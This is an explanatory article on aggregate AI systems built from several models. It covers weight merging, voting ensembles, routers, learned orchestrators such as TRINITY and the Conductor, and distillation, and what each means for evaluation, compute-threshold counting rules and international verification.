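# Aggregate AI models: evaluating and verifying systems built from several models

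## What is an aggregate model, and why is it hard to judge?

An aggregate model, or aggregate, is several AI models combined so that people can use them as one system. The user sees one name, one text box and one answer, but the answer may come from two models, a dozen, or a single model whose parameters came from averaging those of several others. Each model in an aggregate is called a member.

Aggregate models are hard to judge because most AI tests and rules are designed for one model at a time. Test results for the member models may describe the whole system poorly, and a rule written for single models may not specify what to count in an aggregate.

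### Models and the systems around them

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It stores what it learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters (roughly, the weights) together with its architecture, the exact plan for applying those numbers to an input.

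Training sets a model's weights. A developer runs the model on examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the results. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the weights usually stay fixed. Engineers measure the computation for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the amount used to run it. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

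People seldom use a model on its own. They use a system, which consists of one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, content filters or access to the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes, for example, GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with an interface and other software. One of the best-known AI products is thus already an aggregate. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools, keep a memory, make repeated attempts or call other models.

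Sun and colleagues sorted the parts of a typical language-model product into those that belong to the model and those that belong to the wider system. They put the operator's standing instructions, which precede every conversation, outside the model. They also exclude any database the model consults, because neither the instructions nor the database consists of trained parameters. They count an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained later and attached, as part of the model because it can't run alone. Companies use the word "model" more loosely. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind kept the label "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro although the document also describes safety filtering in the product.

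A mixture-of-experts model, a common design, looks like an aggregate but usually isn't one. Its network contains blocks called experts, only some of which are active on a given input. When GPT-4 came out, observers argued over whether it was one model or eight. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), decide such cases by how the parts were trained. The result is one model if a single training process produced both the experts and the gate that picks among them, and a system if a separate gate chooses among eight models that developers trained separately. Sun and colleagues ask instead whether the parts are usable on their own. The two tests give the same answer for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, but they can differ in other cases. An adapter that a second company trains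 a year later is part of the model by the usability test, but whether it passes the training test is much less clear.

### Four ways to combine models, and what an inspector would find

Verification means that one party checks whether another keeps a rule. Software engineers use the word in a weaker sense. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia and Zhu (2024) use it to mean confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, which a developer can do alone. Verification between states is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which the parties to an agreement can determine whether the others are complying, and argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on it. A forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, describes how this worked for nuclear weapons. For two decades, American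 inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. Inspection was easier because missiles are large and had to leave through the factory gate.

How much an aggregate gives an inspector to look at depends on how its operator built it, and there are four main ways.

Weight merging makes one new model, stored in a single file, by averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models. *MoCo* (2026), a catalogue of ways to make models collaborate, points out that the original models often have to share an architecture. An inspector can test the merged model like any other, but may not be able to tell which models went into it, because the file need not record them.

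In an ensemble, several models answer the same question and a program combines their outputs, for instance by a vote. The models' weights stay in separate files. Every model runs on every question, so an inspector who could measure the computing load would see the sum of the models' loads.

In a routing system, a component called the router sends each request to one member. Someone who tries the product with a few hundred ordinary questions might therefore never get an answer from the member that handles unusual ones. An inspector also has to examine several files and the router, which may itself be a small trained model.

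In orchestration, a model or program called the orchestrator divides a task among the members, checks their work and composes the answer. Evaluators have more to examine here than in any other kind of aggregate, because they have to cover the members, the orchestrator, and all the instructions and drafts that pass between them. Many of those instructions and drafts exist only while the system is running.

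Operators also mix these methods. A merged model can be one member of an ensemble, and a router can pass hard requests to an orchestrator.

The methods also differ in how much access they need to the members, and *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) sorts them on that basis. Merging requires the weights, but routing requires only an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a company's model without getting its weights. Ensembles that vote on finished answers and orchestrators that pass text between models can also work through an API. An operator can therefore build an aggregate largely from other companies' models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, for example, takes requests at one address and calls on a changeable pool of models. An inspector who visited such an operator might find one program and a set of account passwords, while the members ran in other firms' data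 centres, perhaps in other countries.

### Neighbouring terms

"Aggregate model" is not a settled term, and several others in the literature overlap with it. The most common is "compound AI system", which *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. Schiestle and Imbrie define it as a set of distinct components that includes at least one AI model. A lone language model with a search tool meets that definition, and so, on their account, does a lone model with a step that first rewrites the user's question. Neither is an aggregate, because each has only one model. A merged model is an aggregate but hardly a compound system, since only one component remains after the merge. It also lacks the "explicit control logic" that is central to the definition in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management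 for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), meaning the rules that determine which component handles an input and how the results are combined.

Bengio and colleagues define a "multi-agent system" as a set of AI agents that interact, for example by cooperating or competing, and that may adjust to each other's actions and goals. The agents can all be copies of one model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies this arrangement, which it calls "aggregation", where a designer gives many copies different instructions and combines their outputs. Such a system has only one set of weights, so it isn't an aggregate in the sense defined above, but its overall behaviour may still surprise someone who has tested only one copy. People in the field often use "compound AI system" and "multi-agent system" interchangeably, according to the survey *Compound AI Systems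 Optimization* (2025).

"Ensemble" is the least consistently used of these words. *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025) counts both weight merging and routing as kinds of ensembling, whereas *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024) treats merging as a separate strategy. A finding about "ensembles" may therefore concern a single merged model, so it helps to check which sense each paper uses before comparing their results.

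### Models A, B and C

An invented example shows both difficulties. An operator sells an assistant under one name, but three models, A, B and C, produce its answers. The operator owns C but can reach A and B only through APIs, so it cannot merge the three.

| Model | Owner | Who holds the weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A company in a second country | Its owner | 6 × 10²⁵ | 80 |
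| B | A company in a third country | Its owner | 5 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
| C | The operator | The operator | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60 |

The last column comes from an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* separates evaluations that look only at a model's outputs from those that look at effects on users, decisions or connected systems. This one is of the first, simpler kind, a benchmark of 100 yes-or-no questions that an evaluator put to each model separately. The highest score, A's 80, is the best-member baseline. The combination has to beat it to show that combining helped on this test.

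If the assistant now answers by majority vote, it could score anywhere from 55 to 100, depending on how the models' errors overlap, which the table doesn't show. If no two models ever fail on the same question, the other two outvote every error and the assistant gets all 100 right. If B fails wherever A does and C fails wherever B does, at least two models are wrong on 30 questions and the assistant scores 70, which is worse than A alone. In the worst case, the 90 errors fall in pairs on 45 questions, and the assistant scores 55. If an orchestrator replaced the vote, even knowing the overlap would not be enough to predict the score, because each model would be working on fragments of tasks and on other models' drafts, which were not part of its own test.

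People who evaluate single-model products already face a version of this problem. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, notes that much evaluation research has looked at models although people use systems, and that a model with strong scores may still fail once a developer embeds it in a product. Xia and Zhu give the example of a self-driving car. Testing the model that recognises objects during parking does not establish that the car is safe, since the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat over obscene material that the app had produced. According to Sun and colleagues, the court attributed the fault to the developers' system rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the system had elicited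 the material.

These examples are good evidence that a model's surroundings change its behaviour, but most of them concern a single model, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when the surroundings include other models. Single-model tests have limits too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI as a whole, in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

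Testing the assistant itself is a sound remedy, but the result holds only for the configuration tested. The operator can later replace B, or give A two votes, without changing the product's name.

The other difficulty is deciding how a legal threshold applies to an aggregate. Suppose a law attaches duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A, B and C each fall below the line, but their sum, 1.3 × 10²⁶, is above it. Adding them up treats the assistant as one large model trained with all that compute, and there is no particular reason to expect three voting models to match such a model. If regulators count only the largest member, the figure is 6 × 10²⁵, and adding more models of that size or smaller doesn't change it. If they count only the compute the operator spent on training, the figure is 2 × 10²⁵. None of these figures includes inference compute, although the assistant runs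 three models for every question.

A counting rule is the part of a law or treaty that settles what to add up and compare with the limit. A rule written for single models may give no answer for an aggregate model, and draft treaties that limit training compute face the same problem. "AI model" is also a less developed legal term than "AI system". Sun and colleagues reviewed official documents and academic papers and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They describe many of the "AI model" definitions as derivative. They warn that where the boundary between model and system is unclear, duties can fall on the wrong party, on two parties at once, or on nobody.

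In the assistant example, A's owner has tested A but may not know that B is in the same product. The operator knows about all three models but can access only C's weights. An inspector trying to confirm the figure of 1.3 × 10²⁶ would need training records from three companies in three countries, two of which might never have agreed to the rule.

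## How are several models combined into one system?

The methods differ most in when they combine the models. Weight merging produces a single model before any requests arrive. Voting, routing and orchestration happen on every request and don't change the member models. Distillation comes last, when a developer trains a new model on an aggregate's outputs.

### Weight merging

Merging usually starts from one base model that developers have fine-tuned in several directions, which means that they trained it further on narrower sets of examples. The simplest merge of two such models is a weighted average:

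θ_merged = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to ½ gives the plain average. A common variant, Task Arithmetic, works with what each fine-tuning run changed. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, write it as

W_merged = W₀ + λ(α₁ΔW₁ + … + αₙΔWₙ), with ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

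where W₀ holds the base model's weights, αᵢ sets how much model i contributes, and λ scales the total. A negative αᵢ subtracts what a model learned.

A toy network with two hidden units shows how averaging weights differs from Task Arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights (1, −1), it returns 3 for inputs of both 3 and −3. One developer fine-tunes it to return larger values for positive inputs and gets (1.2, −1). Another does the same for negative inputs and gets (1, −1.4). Averaging the two sets of weights gives (1.1, −1.2), which keeps half of each change. Task Arithmetic with every coefficient set to 1 adds both changes to the base weights and gives (1.2, −1.4), which keeps all of each change. Real fine-tuning runs often change the same weight in opposite directions,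 so adding the changes seldom preserves both in full.

Suppose a third developer trains the same network from scratch and arrives at (−1, 1). This network behaves exactly like (1, −1), because only the order of the two units differs. But the average of the two is (0, 0), which returns zero for every input. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the order of hidden units is arbitrary, so a network with d hidden layers of n units has (n!)^d orderings that all compute the same function. Models fine-tuned from the same base model keep its ordering, so their weights still correspond. For unrelated models, researchers can try to match the units before averaging, though mismatches often remain.

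The distance between the models' weights also matters. Song and Zheng show that when two models have a common ancestor, the averaged model's loss (its error on the training objective) exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. In the toy network, the squared distance is 0.2 between the two fine-tuned versions and 8 between the two that differ in order. The members need a shared architecture because averaging pairs weights by position.

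Merging can fail even when the models share an ancestor, if further training has changed them a lot. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The starting model averaged 31.3 across seven categories of test, and a merge of lightly trained versions reached 36.9. When the versions had also gone through mid-training, a longer stage on large collections of specialised text, the merged model barely functioned, scoring 6.5.

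*Model soups* (2022) reported that merging several fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights often gave a better model with no extra inference compute. Hitit and colleagues took twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and merged random subsets of them using six methods. Only Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat the base model and every individual version, and the gain was generally under 1% averaged over sixteen benchmarks. TIES, a more elaborate method, keeps only the largest weight changes and discards those whose direction conflicts with the majority. It stayed close to the base model, but Hitit and colleagues ran it with a scaling factor of λ = 0.1, which may account for some of that.

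Better results have come from searching for a good way to combine the models. In the newsletter issue *Import AI 367*, Clark describes how Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the mixing proportions for each layer and to send text through layers from different models. The resulting Japanese mathematics model had 7 billion parameters and outscored some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion. This result and that of Hitit and colleagues can both be right, because the search optimised for chosen tasks, whereas Hitit and colleagues measured broad averages at fixed settings.

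### Ensembles: averages, votes and judges

The most fine-grained way to combine models' outputs is to average their probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program can average these probabilities across the models, use the result to choose the next token, add that token to the text every model is continuing, and repeat.

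Suppose the next token is "yes" or "no", and models A, B and C from the earlier example give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.6, so the ensemble answers "yes". If the program instead counts each model's more probable token as one vote, "no" wins by two to one. The same three models can therefore give opposite answers under different combining rules, so an evaluator who knows only which models are in the ensemble can't predict its answer.

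Averaging requires each model's probabilities, which an API may not return. The models must also share a vocabulary, or someone must build a translation between their vocabularies. Voting needs only each model's final answer. The program extracts these answers, counts the matching ones and returns the most common, with some rule for ties. This works for multiple-choice questions and numbers, but not for essays or long programs, because no two are identical.

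A judge can handle free text. It is usually another language model, which gets the question with all the candidate answers and either picks one or writes a new answer from them. A judge that only picks can't get a question right if every member got it wrong, so its ceiling is the share of questions that at least one member solves. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calculated this ceiling for a pool of seven models. A judge that writes its own answer can exceed the ceiling, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Both kinds of judge make errors of their own, so an evaluator has to test the judge as well as the members.

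### Routers

A router saves the cost of running every member on every request. To train one, a developer first needs a record of which member does best on which kind of request. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DiPaCo*, give a clear recipe, although they were routing among parts of one network:

1. They set aside some texts and had every candidate part score each one by how probable it found the text.
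2. They labelled each text with the candidate that scored highest.
3. They trained a small classifier to predict that label from the text's first 32 tokens.
4. They used the classifier to assign all the other texts.

A developer who routes among chat models can follow the same steps with a different score, such as whether the answer was correct or what it cost.

The classifier receives only the opening of the text, not the candidates' answers, so it can't detect when the chosen member has failed. Douillard and colleagues also tried a router that ignored the scores and grouped similar texts together, and it did consistently worse. A trained router can do worse than picking a member at random. When Xu and colleagues tested a trained router called RouterDC on a set of reasoning questions, it scored 0.28, while random selection scored 0.32.

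If the operator replaces one of the models, the router's training labels still describe the old one. Until someone retrains the router, the new model gets the requests its predecessor was good at.

### Learned orchestration: TRINITY and the Conductor

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, describe earlier multi-model routers as classifiers that choose from a list of models or human-designed arrangements. Two systems from Sakana AI, TRINITY and the Conductor, also learn how to divide the work. Both used the same pool of seven members: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-weight entries. Two of the open-weight entries are Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, so the seven members have only six sets of weights.

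TRINITY's coordinator is a small language model with about 0.6 billion parameters, plus an added layer of about 10,000 weights. At each turn it processes the user's question and the transcript so far. The system throws away any text the small model writes and uses only its internal numbers at one position near the end, which the added layer turns into ten scores, seven for the members and three for the roles. The chosen member then gets the transcript and a short prompt for one of these roles:

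- A thinker plans, breaks the problem down or criticises what exists so far.
- A worker produces something concrete, such as a derivation or a piece of code.
- A verifier checks the current solution and returns either "accept" or "revise".

The system tidies the member's message, adds it to the transcript and starts the next turn. It stops when a verifier accepts or when it reaches the turn limit, which was five in the main experiments.

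The coordinator receives a reward only at the end of each run, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward, worked poorly with this signal because each weight had only a tiny effect on the outcome and every trial required running several large models. Xu and colleagues instead used an evolutionary method, which makes about 32 slightly altered copies of the coordinator's trainable weights, runs each copy 16 times, averages the copies, counting the more successful ones more heavily, and repeats the process from that average. The coordinator trained this way solved 61.5% of a set of programming problems, compared with 25.3% for one trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method.

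Xu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The full version averaged 70.4 on four benchmarks. Without roles it averaged 67.0, and with GPT-5 filling every role it averaged 66.0. So both the roles and the mixture of models contributed, at least in these runs, which capped the length of each answer. On the programming problems, the trained coordinator used only the three closed models of the seven, so testing TRINITY on code alone would not evaluate the other four.

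The Conductor is a language model with 7 billion parameters that takes the question and writes out the whole workflow in words before any member starts. The plan has three lists of equal length, which give the instruction for each step, the number of the member that will carry it out, and an access list of the earlier results available to that member. In one example from Nielsen and colleagues, the task is to count certain sections of an array. The Conductor assigns model 2 to devise an efficient algorithm, then assigns model 0 to implement it in Python with access to model 2's answer. Work stops after the last planned step, and that step's output goes to the user. A plan can have up to five steps, and the average was three.

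During training, the Conductor writes a batch of plans for each question. A plan scores 0 if the software can't read its lists, 0.5 if it runs but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The training algorithm then makes the plans that score above the batch's average more likely and the others less likely. Nielsen and colleagues needed only 960 problems and 200 rounds of training.

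The basic Conductor plans before any member runs, so it can't react when one fails. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that can name itself as a worker. When it does, it gets its earlier plan and the result, and either returns that result or writes a new plan, up to a set number of times.

They trained another version on a randomly chosen subset of the members for each question, so that it would work with whatever members a user allows. It did well when restricted to the closed models or to the open ones. Those models were all in the original pool, so the test is good evidence that an operator can remove members but weaker evidence that an operator can add an unfamiliar one.

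Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, that learned to choose the same members in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger one still scored higher, and they traced the difference to the instructions it wrote. An inspector who confirmed every member and how often each one ran could therefore miss a change in what the system can do.

### Parts trained apart and joined later

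A mixture-of-experts model also has a router, but one that works inside the network. It chooses experts afresh for every token, at every layer that contains them:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Mᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here x is the network's internal representation of the token, Mᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the router's weight for that expert. The tokens in a single sentence pass through many combinations of experts, and no expert produces an answer by itself. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) describes the usual practice, in which the routed parts train jointly with the rest of the network.

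In 2024 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind loosened this arrangement with DiPaCo, short for "distributed path composition". They divided a network into levels, each with several interchangeable modules. Two levels of 16 modules gave 256 possible paths through the network, each with 150 million parameters. A router assigned each training text to a path, and separate groups of chips trained the paths, each on its own texts. Every few hundred steps, the groups whose paths shared a module averaged their changes to it. The complete network never had to be held in one place during training or use.

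Douillard and colleagues compared DiPaCo with an ordinary model of 1.3 billion parameters by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. The ordinary model scored 11.41. DiPaCo scored 12.39 when it routed each text once, and 12.22 when each path also stopped training at its own best point. It matched the ordinary model, at 11.38, only when the router could also switch paths every 64 tokens during the test. Training DiPaCo took 45% less time than training the ordinary model but, by a rough calculation from the published figures, used about twenty times as much computation. Douillard and colleagues list poor FLOP efficiency as the main limitation.

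Clark saw this as a threat to AI policy, because much of that policy assumes that a model is a single thing in one big data centre. DiPaCo weakens the assumption about location, but it doesn't hide a large amount of training compute, because the total went up. It is also a doubtful example of an aggregate, because one team trained all the paths in a single coordinated run.

Later work has developed the two halves of the idea separately. One half is training a single model across scattered chips that rarely communicate. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that this matched ordinary centralised training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Because it produces one normal model, it matters for finding training runs but has little to do with aggregates.

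A system can also combine parts that different people trained. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Everyone starts from the same public model. Each contributor adds one new expert beside the public one and trains it on private data, along with a router entry, a short list of numbers used to select the expert for suitable inputs. Everything else stays frozen. A coordinator then puts all the experts in one mixture-of-experts network and stacks their router entries, with no joint training. A contributor can withdraw by having its expert and router entry deleted.

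The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible, as a common ancestor does in weight merging. When Shi and colleagues let each expert train freely, the experts drifted too far apart to combine. With the frozen model in place, the combined model improved on the public model by 41% on average and on earlier merging techniques, including weight averaging and output ensembling, by about 10%. However, one team acted as all the contributors, using data sets that stood in for private ones.

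Morrison and colleagues extended the method to the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Freezing the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use with the vocabulary layers frozen and 46.4 when they could change. The researchers therefore let some shared layers change during training, averaged them afterwards, and trained a small router on 5% of the fine-tuning data. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 from retraining a single model on all the data.

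They then replaced the code expert with a better one and retrained the router, which raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9. No other category moved by as much as 2 points. This suggests that test results may survive an upgrade, but the same team built both experts from similar ingredients. On chat, the combined model scored 38.7, down from the starting model's 48.9, a drop that the overall score does not show.

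The two definitions from the previous section classify joined models of this kind differently. They are systems under Schiestle and Imbrie's training test, because their experts were trained separately, but single models under the usability test of Sun, Parker and colleagues, because an expert can't run without the layers around it. *EMO* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which experts are trained together but can run separately. It trains a mixture-of-experts model in one run but makes the tokens of each document share a limited pool of experts, so that groups of experts specialise and can later work without the rest. A developer could then test one large model and release several smaller ones cut from it.

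These combined models are still fairly small. The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters, whereas Song and Zheng list openly available single models with up to 405 billion.

### Distillation, and how systems turn back into models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another model or of an aggregate. A developer sends the aggregate many requests, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce the same answers. In the running example, the operator could collect the assistant's answers and use them to train C. C would then run without A or B, and its file would not list the models it had learned from. The operator could do this without the help or knowledge of the owners of A and B.

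Developers also combine distillation with the other methods. Hitit and colleagues cite a project that merged models with different training objectives to make a strong teacher for a student model. One member of the TRINITY and Conductor pools, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is itself a distilled model. An aggregate can therefore depend on models that are not in its list of members.

Schiestle and Imbrie describe a broader pattern called system-to-model innovation, in which developers first improve performance by building a system around models and later build that improvement into a single model. Their leading example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It used one network to judge positions and another to propose moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with one network and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessors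 after 72 hours of training on 4 of Google's TPU chips, whereas AlphaGo had needed months and 48 chips. Their examples also include OpenAI's o1. Users had found that language models did better when prompted to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained a model to do so by default.

Neither case involves distillation, and each is weaker evidence about aggregates than it first appears. AlphaGo Zero also dropped human games from its training, so its gains can't all be attributed to using a single network. The technique behind o1 came from prompting one model, not from combining several. OneGen is a closer example because it uses one model both to search documents and to write answers, replacing two separate models, but Schiestle and Imbrie say there is no evidence yet of wide adoption. They chose their cases to illustrate the pattern, so the cases don't show how often single models absorb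 the gains made by systems. Still, they reasonably conclude that people who build systems around models can give early warning of what the next models will do.

### The methods compared

The table sets the methods side by side. It includes standard mixture-of-experts models for contrast.

| Method | What it combines | When | Who must cooperate | Can an operator swap a member after testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
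| Weight merging | Weights | Before use | Whoever holds the weights; nobody if they are public | Only by making a new file |
| Averaging probabilities | Next-token probabilities | At every token | Owners whose APIs would have to return probabilities | Yes, if the vocabularies match |
| Voting | Finished answers | At every request | Nobody, beyond ordinary API access | Yes, at once |
| Judge | Finished answers | At every request | Nobody, beyond ordinary API access | Yes, including the judge |
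| Router | Nothing; one member answers | At every request | Nobody, beyond ordinary API access | Yes, but the router still reflects the old member until retraining |
| TRINITY | Messages, turn by turn | During a request | Nobody, beyond ordinary API access | Yes, but the coordinator learned its choices with the old members |
| Conductor | Results of planned steps | During a request | Nobody, beyond ordinary API access | Removing members works after extra training; adding new ones is less certain |
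| DiPaCo | Modules that paths share | During training | Every group, throughout training | Douillard and colleagues did not test this |
| Separately trained experts | Expert blocks around a shared model | Before use | Every contributor, who must start from the same model | Yes, without retraining the other experts |
| Standard mixture of experts | Expert blocks | During one joint training run | One developer | Not normally |
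| Distillation | An aggregate's answers | After the aggregate exists, before the student's use | Nobody, beyond ordinary API access | The student has no members left to swap |

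## When do several models together outperform the best of them?

Combining models helps when they fail on different questions and the system has a way to identify which answer to trust. Operators often meet neither condition fully, and simple arithmetic shows how much of the benefit they lose.

### Votes and ceilings

If three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them scores 78.4%. Independent means that one model's failure on a question doesn't change the others' chance of failing on it. The vote is right when all three models are right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441 because any of the three could be the one that fails. All three fail together on only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of questions, so a perfect selector, which picks a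 right answer whenever at least one model has it, would score 97.3%, the maximum for any selector.

If the three models always fail on the same questions, the vote and the ceiling both stay at 70%. The table gives these two cases and three others, all in percent.

| Members' accuracy | Errors | Average member | Best member | Majority vote | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | All on the same questions | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
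| 70, 70, 70 | Half shared | 70 | 70 | 74.2 | 83.7 |
| 70, 70, 70 | Independent | 70 | 70 | 78.4 | 97.3 |
| 40, 40, 40 | Independent | 40 | 40 | 35.2 | 78.4 |
| 80, 70, 60 | Independent | 70 | 80 | 78.8 | 97.6 |

In the "half shared" row, the models are all right or all wrong together on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest, which cuts the gain from voting from 8.4 points to 4.2. The row of 40s shows that voting can also lower accuracy, because a majority of poor models is usually wrong.

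The last row shows the invented assistant built from A, B and C. Even with independent errors, its vote scores 78.8, which beats the average member but not A. The operator could give the better models more weight. For independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. B and C together can't outvote A, so the best weighted vote repeats A's answers. Here B and C are useful only if the system has information about individual questions, for example that C is good at chemistry.

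The gap between the vote's accuracy and the ceiling is the most that better selection could add. Selection is easiest when something outside the models can check an answer, such as running a program against tests. When a question has few possible answers, though, a high ceiling is weak evidence that the models have knowledge the vote misses. On yes-or-no questions, three people tossing coins would reach a ceiling of 87.5%, because at least one of them would be right that often.

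### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking them.

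More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. An operator who combines the strongest models from several companies may therefore get less variety than expected. Using a judge instead of a vote has the same problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

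Shared wrong answers matter most in larger groups. If five models vote on a question with ten options, two correct votes can win if the three wrong votes go to different options, but wrong votes often agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would have reached 95% by voting. An operator would have done better to use the best model alone, but identifying it requires a test with known answers.

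Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. If three forecasters have errors of the same typical size, no overall bias, and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2ρ)/3 of one forecaster's squared error. With ρ at 0.77, that is 85%, so two extra models remove only 15% of the squared error. Adding more similar models could remove at most 23%.

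The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three people removes 53% of the squared error. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research with other questions, and because some events surprise every forecaster at once. Still, a gap this wide suggests that three leading chatbots are a poor substitute for three independent opinions.

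### Outputs that no single query can produce

Combining outputs can change more than accuracy. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (ICML 2026), Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan study when combining several outputs gives a result that no single query could. Their theory concerns copies of one model, but they also ran some experiments with different models.

They describe an output by how much of each of several ingredients it contains. Their examples use three ingredients, so [1, 0, 1] has one unit of the first, none of the second and one of the third. The designer can't reward ingredients directly, only two broader features, which stand for an imprecise prompt. Ingredient 1 adds to the first feature, ingredient 2 adds to the second, and each unit of ingredient 3 adds q to both. Each copy of the model then produces the output that earns the most reward within a fixed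 total of ingredients and its own abilities.

The simplest mechanism is called support expansion. Suppose the designer wants half a unit each of ingredients 1 and 2. That mixture scores 0.5 on both features, but a whole unit of ingredient 3 scores q = 0.6 on both, so a model rewarded for both features will never choose the mixture. The designer can instead reward one copy of the model for the first feature alone, which gives [1, 0, 0], and another for the second, which gives [0, 1, 0]. Averaging the two outputs produces the desired mixture.

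Feasibility expansion gets around a limit on what the model can do. Suppose ingredient 3 is good material and the other two are different kinds of rubbish, and the model can't produce good material without at least as much rubbish. One copy produces [1, 0, 1] and another [0, 1, 1]. Keeping only what they have in common leaves [0, 0, 1], which no copy could have produced alone. Similarly, if you ask for two reading lists and keep only the papers that appear on both, you remove the invented papers, provided the two lists contain different ones.

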